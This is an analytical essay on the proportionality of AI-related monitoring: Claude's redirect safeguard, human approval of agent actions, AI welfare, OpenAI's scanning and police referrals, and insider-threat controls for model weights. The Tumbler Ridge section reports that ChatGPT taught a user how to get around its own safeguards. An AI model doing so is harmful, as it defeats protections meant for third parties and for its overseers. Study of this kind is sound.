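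The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access. This access should produce better evidence, though outsiders may not see much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which dealt with a different question, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

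### Isolation and redirected requests

Some alternatives prevent harm without anyone reading what the model writes. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. If a test network really has no outside connection, a model can't use it to break into a stranger's computer, whatever the model writes in its reasoning. Isolation doesn't work for an agent that answers customers' emails, so the company has to restrict the agent's tools or check its actions.

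The burden of blocking an answer depends heavily on how the software does it. Claude Fable 5 can block requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), Anthropic says that this happens in under 5% of sessions and that the safeguard sometimes catches harmless requests because it is tuned conservatively.

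Anthropic's 5% figure covers all redirected sessions and does not separate out the harmless ones. As with flagged chats, real attempts are probably so rare that nearly all redirected sessions are harmless.

That error rate would be alarming for referrals to the police, but it may be acceptable for redirection to the weaker model, because a user who triggers the safeguard by mistake still gets an answer. Redirection is also milder than refusal, so refusal fails stage three if the weaker model can't give dangerous help.

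But the average doesn't show how unevenly the burden falls. A novelist may trigger the safeguard twice a year, and a toxicologist every morning. The toxicologist can hardly use the best model for her work, which is closer to a moderate interference than a light one. Access for verified specialists would help her, though she would have to show the company who she is. At launch, for example, Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards, to approved biology researchers, among others.

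Protecting privacy can also conflict with avoiding wrongly blocked work, as the dispute over data retention shows. One of Anthropic's stated reasons for keeping prompts for 30 days was to reduce false positives, so a company that stores less may block more harmless requests. To weigh these two aims, a reviewer needs to know how often the safeguard redirects harmless questions in each field, how much worse the weaker model's answers are, and how quickly users can get a mistake corrected. The company could measure how often harmless biology questions are redirected, without reading users' chats, by testing ordinary questions that biologists write from their work.

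### Matching oversight to the stakes

Requiring a person to approve everything an agent does soon becomes unworkable, even though it looks safe. If a team's agents take 600 actions a day and each approval takes five minutes, the team needs to spend 50 hours a day on approvals. People would start clicking "approve" without reading the requests.

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes three levels of oversight for agents that write software at banks and other regulated firms. Fixed rules sort tasks by whether regulators require human oversight of the function, how close the code is to customers, whether the firm can reverse the change, and how sensitive the data is. Kang's examples come from a fictional bank:

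- Changing the threshold for approving loans: a person approves the agent's plan before it writes any code, and approves the result before release.
- Changing the money-transfer screen in the banking app: the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves the release.
- Adding a field to an internal log: the agent works alone, and software monitors the result.

A task can move to a lighter level only if it meets certain conditions, including at least 20 consecutive releases without problems. Any anomaly immediately moves it to a stricter level. Kang estimates from a model of how firms work that the scheme keeps 84% to 97% of the speed of AI coding. This estimate cannot replace a trial.

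Grading of this kind suits the necessity stage because it avoids heavy oversight where light oversight would work as well. Kang reserves the lightest level for tasks that are low-risk in every respect, but under the published rules, reversibility and data sensitivity count only for code that serves customers at least indirectly. If an agent wrote a script that permanently deletes staff medical records from an internal archive, the script might get the lightest level of oversight. This gap matters for AI companies because many of their most consequential tasks are internal, including training runs and changes to the monitoring itself. An AI company should first check whether an action is reversible and require a person's approval if it isn't, whether or not the action serves customers.

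More oversight can also mean more intrusion. A person who approves an agent's work on a patient's file may have to see the file. Where possible, the approver should review the agent's proposed action, such as "send three documents to this address", and open the documents only if something looks wrong.

### Whether the model's own interests count

Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). If models' interests do matter in this way, a model whose outputs are monitored may itself be a rights-holder.

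Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) argue in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* that the tension is moderately strong. Safety researchers constrain, deceive, watch and alter AI systems, and doing these things to people or animals would raise serious ethical questions. The paper recommends that researchers look for measures that serve both safety and welfare.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, objects that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, which would leave no AI welfare to weigh. He also calls protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026).

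Suleyman may be right that current models feel nothing, but he is more confident than the evidence allows, because nobody has a test that could settle the question. His prediction about control is plausible and deserves study, but it concerns what companies teach their models. A reviewer can write a line about a model's possible interests in an assessment without training any model on it.

Alexy's formula is little help with that line, because it discounts even the most improbable harm by no more than a factor of four. Even a very improbable serious harm to the model would therefore count at least as much as a light but certain intrusion on a user. It is also unclear which of the model's interests monitoring would affect. Even if a model can suffer, there is little reason to think it suffers when somebody reads its output. Retraining, or tests that deceive the model, seem more likely to affect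 its interests.

A sensible compromise is to record the model's possible interests separately and use them only to choose between measures that protect people equally well and burden people equally. If two tests find the same faults and one involves weeks of simulated cruelty, the company should use the other. It should not monitor a model less closely for the model's sake while the evidence for those interests is this weak, partly because a company could use its model's supposed privacy as an excuse to keep inspectors out.

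Anthropic's ban also makes the model's possible interests a reason to monitor people, since a company has to find cruel users before it can stop them. Preventing possible suffering may well be a legitimate aim, but the premise that a model can suffer is too uncertain to justify a serious interference under Alexy's epistemic law. That premise might justify software that ends an abusive conversation and keeps no record, but it would not justify having staff read a user's chats.

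## Applying the test to surveillance of users for misuse

Monitoring users for signs of violence restricts their privacy from the start, so the four-stage test clearly applies. It also differs from monitoring for biological weapons, because angry or frightening messages are far more common than requests for help with a pathogen, and one possible response is to send the police to somebody's home.

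### What OpenAI scans and who reads it

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software examines what ChatGPT users write and how they behave. It uses tools including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known harmful material. When the software flags a conversation or an account, trained staff review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, in which the company grades the risk against structured criteria. Users can appeal against a ban.

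OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A year earlier, its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) set the threshold at an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The newer criteria also allow a referral when the user never mentions a target, a method or a date. This makes "imminent" hard to interpret, since staff may now find an imminent risk in chats that give no timing. A user who reads the policy can tell that a detailed plan for tomorrow would lead to a referral, but not whether a month of vague revenge fantasies would.

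In 2025 OpenAI had a different rule for suicidal users. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that staff also look for scams, cyberattacks and propaganda, focusing on patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges. That work needs its own assessment. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, describes contractors who read chats and rate ChatGPT's replies. Their work also needs a separate assessment, because it serves a different aim, improving the product.

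### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, and then killed herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that her conversations described scenarios involving gun violence and that some employees wanted to tell the police. Roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

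OpenAI banned the account and made no referral. Its vice president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). The company discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public.

O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the same account today, because experts had since helped it make its criteria more flexible. She said the experts became involved "several months" before the letter, so the looser criteria may already have applied when the shooting happened. If they did, staff might have caught the case by reviewing accounts they had already banned. About a week after the letter, the Canadian government asked for such a review, covering a year of flagged messages (The Logic, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Any company that lowers its threshold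 should review past cases without being asked, or at least the recent ones.

The ban achieved little. It alerted a possibly dangerous person that somebody had noticed her, without informing anyone who could protect others. In September an American journalist revealed some of her conversations, and Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that the chatbot had taught her how to get around its own safeguards. A model that refused to do that would have been a useful safeguard, and nobody would have had to read her chats.

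### Two referrals

OpenAI's best-documented success is in Brazil. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 36-year-old farmer who allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to plan the killing of his eight-year-old son and an attack on the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his queries, without ChatGPT's replies.

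The referral may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail for nearly two months. The lawyer's complaint matters in either case. If the police receive only half a conversation, the missing half might show that the user was writing a story, or that the model introduced the violent idea. A company should send enough of the exchange for an investigator to judge what the user meant, even though sending less seems less intrusive.

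*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a case in Florida in which a woman allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged her chats, an employee read them, and the company told the local police that the threat was credible. According to the sheriff, she admitted using Claude like a "diary". She now faces a felony charge for making a written threat. Because that charge concerns what she wrote, even a conviction would not show that she was going to attack anyone.

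### Why single cases cannot settle suitability

People who want more referrals cite Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI cites Brazil. Each case belongs to one of four groups:

| | The user would have attacked someone | The user would not have attacked anyone |
|---|---|---|
| The company made a referral | A success, if the police could act | A mistaken referral |
| The company made no referral | A missed attacker | Correctly left alone |

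To judge whether referrals serve their aim, a reviewer needs to know roughly how many people are in each group. She can learn very little about that from news stories. A missed attacker makes headlines around the world, but someone the police visited over a short story may well tell nobody. Newspapers don't write about the people correctly left alone, who are by far the largest group.

The groups are also hard to tell apart. If the police take away a man's guns and nothing happens, nobody can be sure that anything would have happened otherwise. OpenAI missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but nobody knows whether a referral eight months earlier would have stopped her. That depends on what the police would have found and what the law would have allowed them to do.

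### The missing figures

OpenAI announced on October 30 that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that the post did not specify which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the post also did not say how many chats ChatGPT had ended or how many accounts OpenAI had banned or paused.

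A proportionality judgement needs at least these figures:

| Missing figure | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Chats and users scanned | To know how many people the scanning affects |
| Flags | To work out how often the software is wrong |
| Conversations that staff opened, and how much they read | To count the intrusions by human readers |
| Referrals by country and type of threat | To see whether staff apply the threshold consistently, and what kind of police response to expect |
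| Referrals in which the police found no danger | To estimate the harm to innocent users |
| Other outcomes, such as a weapon found, medical help or a conviction | To estimate the benefit |
| Attackers whom staff had reviewed and not referred | To see what the threshold misses |

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals in a quarter is about one user in a million, or fewer. Staff may read conversations much more often than they make referrals. If they opened a hypothetical 100 conversations for each referral, they would read about 20,000 a quarter, and if they opened 5,000, they would read a million. The published number of referrals is compatible with either ratio.

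OpenAI already publishes better statistics about a similar activity, disclosing user data at the request of governments. It reports how many requests it received, how many led it to disclose data, and how many accounts were involved. In the second half of 2025, it received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Referrals in one quarter outnumbered emergency requests in the previous half-year by about seven to one, but the public knows less about the referrals.

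The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026. It has promised "relevant data" without listing any measures. Months earlier, Geist (2026) had argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that companies should have to disclose their referral standards and publish yearly totals.

Outcomes are harder to get than totals because the police don't have to report back. A company could still follow up a random sample of its referrals and ask the receiving force to pick the outcome from a few categories, such as "weapon found", "medical help" and "no concern". Even 50 answers would be much better evidence than two news stories.

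### General and targeted surveillance

The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes general surveillance, which covers everyone, from targeted surveillance, which covers people or places that objective evidence connects with a threat. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the 2014 judgment that struck down the telecoms data retention directive, the court objected that the directive covered practically the whole European population. It applied even to people with not even a remote connection to serious crime, and made no exception for communications protected by professional secrecy.

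In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court allowed governments to order general storage of traffic and location data only when they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The storage must be for a limited period and under independent review. To fight serious crime, governments may order targeted storage, for instance of data about particular suspects or from places with a lot of serious crime. The court also allowed them to use software that searches everyone's traffic and location data for signs of terrorism, under the same national-security condition and provided that a person re-examines each match before the authorities act on it.

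Scanning every consumer chat is general surveillance. A government that ordered companies to scan and store all conversations to prevent ordinary violent crime would probably lose in this court, especially since chats, unlike the telecoms records, reveal content. In *Schrems* (2015), the court went further and held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, so the law's benefits cannot justify it.

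These rulings do not directly bind a company that scans on its own initiative, because the Charter of Fundamental Rights is addressed to EU institutions and to member states when they apply EU law. Unlike a state, a company also cannot arrest anybody. A chatbot company differs from a telephone company too, because it has to process users' words to answer them.

Data protection law gives some guidance on when an AI company may report users to the police. The GDPR's preamble recognises that a company may have a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case. But in a 2023 judgment about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a private company cannot in principle rely on legitimate interests to share information with the police for preventing and detecting crime, because this is unrelated to its business. An occasional report therefore seems easier to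 defend than a system built mainly to supply the police with information. An AI company could reply that its scanning protects its own service from misuse, but this is a reasonable argument for banning users and a weaker one for reporting them.

The rulings become more relevant when governments put pressure on companies. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives and threatened to regulate AI companies that did not change. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI for failing to tell the police, although no court has ever applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). If companies lower their thresholds to satisfy ministers, this has much of the effect of a surveillance law, but without a published rule that a court could examine. A reviewer should then apply standards closer to those for a state.

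### Judging the scanning and the reading

The aim could be "to detect users who intend to seriously injure someone, early enough for staff or the police to prevent it". This aim is legitimate, and it is specific enough to test.

Automated scanning probably passes the next two stages. In Tumbler Ridge and Florida, software flagged the account before any employee looked at it, so scanning finds at least some alarming cases. The obvious alternative is to rely on reports from other people, as social networks partly do, but a chatbot conversation has no other participant to report it. At the balancing stage, the result depends on what the software keeps. A scan that leaves no record of unflagged users is a light interference, and preventing serious violence can justify it even on fairly modest evidence.

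Some of OpenAI's newer tools keep records. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger so that ChatGPT can respond more carefully in later chats. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its internal tests, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others that spanned several conversations. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained mistakes.

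A reviewer should treat storing these notes as being as intrusive as a person reading the chats, but the consequence for the user is mild because the model only answers more cautiously. This trade-off seems good as long as the notes serve only that purpose. If staff could also search them for people to report to the police, a mistaken note could send officers to someone's home, and the company would have to justify that use separately.

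Human reading is harder to justify because it is usually a serious interference. It is probably necessary in some form, since software often can't tell a threat from a scene in a novel. However, OpenAI's staff may review the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour as well as the flagged exchange. A milder procedure would first show reviewers an extract with the account name hidden, and show them more only if the extract looked dangerous. Reading context shouldn't be banned, because it sometimes helps the user by showing that the flagged text is fiction, for example when the next message is "now rewrite it from the detective's point of view". To justify a serious interference, the company should also have results from actual use, which OpenAI has not yet published.

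For most flagged users, staff have milder options than referring them to the police. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with someone who fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Parents with linked accounts already get an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. These measures can't replace the police when someone is about to attack, but they may work as well as a referral when a user is only furious. A company should test them before it lowers its referral threshold.

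### People who stop asking for help

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear surveillance. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after June 2013, when newspapers revealed how widely American intelligence agencies monitored the internet. Reading an encyclopedia article about car bombs is legal, so most of the missing readers had probably done nothing wrong, though the figures do not show directly why they stayed away.

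People in distress can fear the practical consequences of disclosure as well as embarrassment. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, asked 66 therapy patients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, most often being sent to hospital against their will, and nearly half said they would be more honest if that threat were reduced. The sample was small and included only people who had hidden something, so it cannot show how common such concealment is.

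For violent thoughts, the most relevant evidence comes from laws that require therapists to warn people whom a patient threatens. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states that introduced such duties at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This one study should not settle the matter, because states that adopt these laws may differ in other ways and 5% is a surprisingly large effect. But it makes it unsafe to assume that more warnings always reduce violence.

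None of these studies concerned chatbots. A user may confide more in a machine than in a therapist, or may be quicker to leave because switching to another chatbot is easy. How users respond depends largely on what they believe about the threshold. The woman in Florida apparently did not realise that anyone could read her "diary", but people who have read about her arrest may now assume that any dark thought they share will reach the police.

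OpenAI's 2025 rule against referring self-harm cases to the police is a sensible response to this problem, but suicidal and violent thoughts often occur together. For example, a man may write that he wants to die and take his brother with him. A new mother may be horrified by unwanted thoughts of drowning her baby. Her messages contain an identified victim and a method, but she has no wish to act on the thoughts. She needs reassurance or a doctor, and a police visit could frighten her away from seeking either.

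The company can measure some of this without reading more chats. Its software could compare the total number of conversations about suicidal or violent thoughts before and after a widely reported arrest. A sharp drop while other use stayed level would be evidence of a chilling effect. Publishing the referral rate might reduce that effect, because the rate, one user in a million, is probably far lower than most people imagine.

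### Three thresholds for a referral

Suppose that 20 of a company's users will seriously attack someone in the coming months, and that the police prevent a quarter of the attacks by people referred to them. The company is considering three rules: refer to the police every user who makes a threat, only those with a credible plan, or only those who seem about to attack an identified victim. These numbers and all those below are invented.

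| Threshold | Referrals in a quarter | Future attackers referred | Others referred | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any threat | 20,000 | 16 | 19,984 | 4 |
| Credible plan | 500 | 8 | 492 | 2 |
| Imminent attack, identified victim | 60 | 3 | 57 | 0.75 |

All three rules can serve the same legitimate aim, preventing serious violence. The first can easily come to serve a second aim, because police who receive 20,000 angry messages may start prosecuting people for sending them. If the company also intends to punish threats, it should say so and justify that aim separately.

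At the suitability stage, the strictest rule makes a real contribution, though it misses 17 of the 20 attackers. The credible-plan rule does better. Whether the loosest rule does better still depends on how the police cope with 40 times as many referrals as the credible-plan rule produces, since time spent visiting people who were joking leaves less for the other cases. If police prevent only one in ten of the attacks planned by people referred to them, instead of one in four, the loosest rule prevents 1.6 attacks and the credible-plan rule prevents 2. The loosest rule then fails at the necessity stage, because a much less intrusive rule works better. The two rules prevent the same number of attacks if the police's success rate under the loosest rule falls to one in eight. A chilling effect would make the comparison worse for the loosest rule. Even if the police still prevented one in four,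 the rule would lose its whole advantage if just two people who would otherwise have calmed down went on to attack someone.

Even if the police can cope with every referral, the loosest rule does badly at the balancing stage. Compared with the credible-plan rule, it prevents two more attacks but refers 19,492 more people who would have hurt nobody, or about 9,700 for each additional attack prevented. A referral can lead to armed officers at the door or weeks in custody, so a few of these mistaken referrals might end in serious injury.

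The strictest rule is easy to defend. On a scale with only three grades, a killing and a mistaken police visit may both count as serious, but nearly everyone would accept 76 mistaken visits to save a life. The rule's weakness is that it requires an identified victim. Someone who plans to open fire in a shopping centre this afternoon may have no particular victim in mind, and a sensible company would still report them. The rule should still require that the threat be imminent, but not that the victim be identified.

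The choice between the imminent-attack rule and the credible-plan rule depends on how many mistaken referrals are acceptable to prevent one attack, which is contested. The credible-plan rule prevents 1.25 more attacks but refers 435 more people who would have hurt nobody, or 348 for each additional attack prevented. Someone who would accept 500 mistaken referrals to prevent one attack should choose the credible-plan rule, while someone who would accept only 100 should choose the imminent-attack rule. More research could correct the figure of 348, but it could not determine how many mistaken referrals are too many.

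A company can still reduce the disagreement by changing what a referral involves. If a nurse from a local crisis team makes the first visit, a mistaken referral does the user far less harm than 54 days in jail, and many people who would reject 348 police raids might accept 348 such visits. But not every country has crisis teams that could do this, and a company can't control what the police do with a referral.

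The Tumbler Ridge case supports the credible-plan rule less clearly than it seems to. In June 2025, OpenAI employees read the shooter's chats and disagreed about whether they showed a real risk, and the company concluded she had no credible plan. A looser rule might have caught her, but it would also have caught an unknown number of people who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. OpenAI could estimate that number by applying its current criteria to a sample of old flags.

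Giansante favours a legal duty to report and points out that banks and health professionals already have one. But banks risk penalties for failing to report a suspicious payment and very little for reporting an innocent one, and American financial firms now file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year. An AI company with the same incentives would probably come to refer any threat. Geist warns that low standards could expose users to police investigations "or worse", and thinks a company should be judged by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

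Until somebody publishes the outcomes of referrals, the burden of justification favours the stricter rule, but without its requirement that the victim be identified. A company that wants to refer people for credible plans that are not yet imminent could run a trial with a fixed end date, if it tracks what happens to the people it refers. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in one quarter, so it should be able to gather useful evidence within a year.

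## Applying the test to insider-threat programmes in AI companies

The case for monitoring employees is stronger than for users, because employees can do more damage than almost any user. An engineer, for example, may be able to copy the whole model. But employees also have more to lose from being monitored, because the company that reads their messages can dismiss them.

### Three aims

"Reducing insider risk" is as vague an aim as "safety". An insider-threat programme usually has at least three aims, and each needs its own review:

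- Preventing theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A thief with enough computing power could run the model without the company's safeguards.
- Preventing sabotage of training or safeguards. For example, an engineer might secretly weaken the classifier that detects requests for biological weapons.
- Preventing leaks of other secrets, such as research methods and product plans.

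The number of people who could do harm depends on the kind of harm. Perhaps a few dozen people can access the model weights and a few hundred can change training code, while nearly everyone at the company knows something a newspaper would print. A good reason to closely monitor the people with access to the weights therefore doesn't justify monitoring everyone that closely.

The word "leak" is also too broad. It covers both giving a training method to a foreign intelligence service and telling a reporter that the company skipped a safety test. The company should list the disclosures it wants to prevent, and hiding a dangerous fault from the public should not count as a legitimate aim.

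### What is known about the threat

In late September 2026, staff at OpenAI's San Francisco offices found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer who had no authority to attend meetings there. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that he allegedly used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

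Prosecutors charged the OpenAI employee with intercepting conversations, not espionage. According to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), the government had not said whether he was working for a foreign state. Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

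Other cases also concern secrets other than model weights. OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). In a sabotage case, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training.

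None of these cases involved an insider stealing the weights of a leading model. That may be because such thefts are rare, because the defences work, or because nobody noticed. The potential loss is still very large. RAND, an American research organisation, explained in its 2024 report on securing weights that a thief would have an almost unrestrained ability to abuse the model.

### What companies do now

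*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of current programmes. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff, and says it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to visit the building where its most advanced AI team works.

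Anthropic had already published some of its controls in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections under its safety framework. These included requiring two people to authorise access to model weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Because weights are very large files, the speed limit makes them slow to steal. If a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 can leave each day (invented figures), stealing it takes 100 days. The limit protects the weights without recording information about anyone.

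*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, is the most detailed public guide to stronger measures. It describes five levels of protection for the techniques and know-how behind AI models, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and the first is mainly basic computer security.

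| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of measures that affect staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Capable individual hackers | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that learns each person's normal behaviour and flags changes |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Two-person access, checks on communications and travel, reporting of personal relationships that create a conflict or a risk of coercion |
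| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Staff cleared by a single country, no remote work, possibly living on site |

The levels are estimates of what a company would need against a given attacker, not recommendations to adopt those measures. They rest largely on expert judgement, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not quantify how many thefts each measure prevents. The experts agreed that insiders are a primary risk but disagreed about whether the benefits of the costliest measures justify the damage to productivity and culture. A company can use the report as evidence at stage two, but still has to complete stages three and four.

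### European limits on watching staff

European employers already have to answer questions much like those of the four-stage test. The main case is *Bărbulescu v Romania*, in which a company dismissed an engineer over private messages on his work Yahoo Messenger account. A panel of the European Court of Human Rights first found no violation of his privacy, but the court's Grand Chamber disagreed by eleven votes to six (Strasbourg Observers, 2017).

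Barański and Mirosławski (2025), in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Jurisprudence of the European Court*, attribute the difference to how much each group of judges considered. The first panel accepted that the employer had a reasonable purpose and had looked only at the messaging account, without addressing whether it had warned the engineer. The Grand Chamber told national courts to consider six factors, which Mansoori (2017) sets out:

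- Notice: did the employer tell staff clearly, and in advance, what it might monitor?
- Extent: did it record only who contacted whom, or also what they wrote? How long did the monitoring last, and how many people saw the results?
- Reasons: did it have a legitimate reason, and a weightier one for reading content?
- Alternatives: could it have achieved its aim without reading full messages?
- Consequences: what happened to the employee, and did the employer use the results for its stated aim?
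- Safeguards: what protected the employee from abuse, especially if the monitoring was intrusive?

Reasons belong to stage one and alternatives to stage three. The other factors mostly help a reviewer judge how intrusive the monitoring is and whether the benefits justify it. The list puts less emphasis on whether monitoring works, so a company using the list should add that question.

An employer may sometimes monitor staff without telling them. *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2019, concerned a supermarket that was losing stock. Personnel Today reports that the discrepancies were sometimes as high as €20,000. The manager told staff about the visible cameras he installed, but not about the hidden ones filming the checkouts. The supermarket dismissed cashiers and sales assistants whom the hidden cameras had recorded stealing.

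The court found no violation, by fourteen votes to three. The filming lasted ten days and covered an area open to the public. Only three people, including a union representative, watched the recordings before the staff learned of them. The losses suggested that several employees were involved, and a warning might have let them hide the evidence.

The judges did not accept that "the slightest suspicion" of wrongdoing would justify hidden cameras, but this employer had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and had lost a lot of stock. They also noted that staff can expect much more privacy in a closed office than at a checkout, and that these employees had not used other available legal remedies.

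Once OpenAI had found the recorder, a European court would probably have let it hide a camera facing the television for a few days to see who came back. The discovery would not have justified secretly recording every office in case there was another spy.

A company might object that it cannot wait for suspicion, because the supermarket could survive losing some stock, but nobody can recover stolen weights once a foreign state has copied them. This is a good argument for strong controls in advance, but not for secret ones. An announced rule that two people must approve every copy protects the weights before anyone comes under suspicion.

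### Weaker limits in the United States

The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 prohibits intercepting messages, with exceptions for consent and some business uses. An employer can often obtain consent through its staff handbook. New York requires employers to give new hires written notice of electronic monitoring, but does not require them to show that the monitoring is necessary.

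California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, goes further. Since 2023 its main privacy statute has fully covered employees' data. Larger companies may collect this data only as far as is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to their purpose. The state's constitutional right to privacy also binds private companies, unlike the US Bill of Rights, though it leaves employers considerable freedom. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home hid a camera in an office shared by two women to find out who was using a computer at night to view pornography. California's Supreme Court ruled for the employer, partly because the camera never recorded the women and the employer had limited its use.

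An American company can therefore lawfully do many things that would fail the four-stage test. If it also has staff in Europe, the simplest solution may be to apply the stricter standard everywhere.

### Two packages for 2,000 staff

Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, 50 of whom can reach the weights, and is choosing between two packages. All the numbers are invented.

- The broad package records everyone's work messages and keystrokes for two years, and software looks for unusual behaviour. Each of the 50 can still copy the weights alone.
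- The narrow package limits each of the 50 to the access their job requires, and copying the weights takes a second person's approval. The company logs what the 50 do on the servers that hold the weights and keeps the log for a year.

The company has told staff about the monitoring package it uses, whether broad or narrow. The broad package is a serious interference because it records keystrokes, which include deleted drafts, messages to a doctor and complaints about a manager. The narrow package is a moderate interference because it records a limited part of people's work.

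Both packages pass stage one if the aim is to prevent theft of the weights. But the broad package also collects material that managers could use to measure productivity or find out who is organising a union. The company would have to justify those uses separately or prohibit them.

At stage two, the broad package could help a little. Software might detect an engineer preparing to copy files at three in the morning, though the weights may be stolen before anyone reads the alert. If the software wrongly flags 1% of staff each week, it would produce about 1,040 false alarms a year (2,000 × 0.01 × 52), compared with 26 if it monitored only the 50.

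The narrow package prevents theft more directly. Suppose each employee independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights in a given year:

- If all 2,000 could copy the weights alone, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 86%.
- If only the 50 can, the chance is about 5%.
- If any copy takes two of the 50, the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.1%.

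In reality, people's chances of being a thief are not independent, since one thief may recruit another. A careless colleague may also approve a copy without checking what it is for. But these weaknesses would have to be very large to cancel out the advantage.

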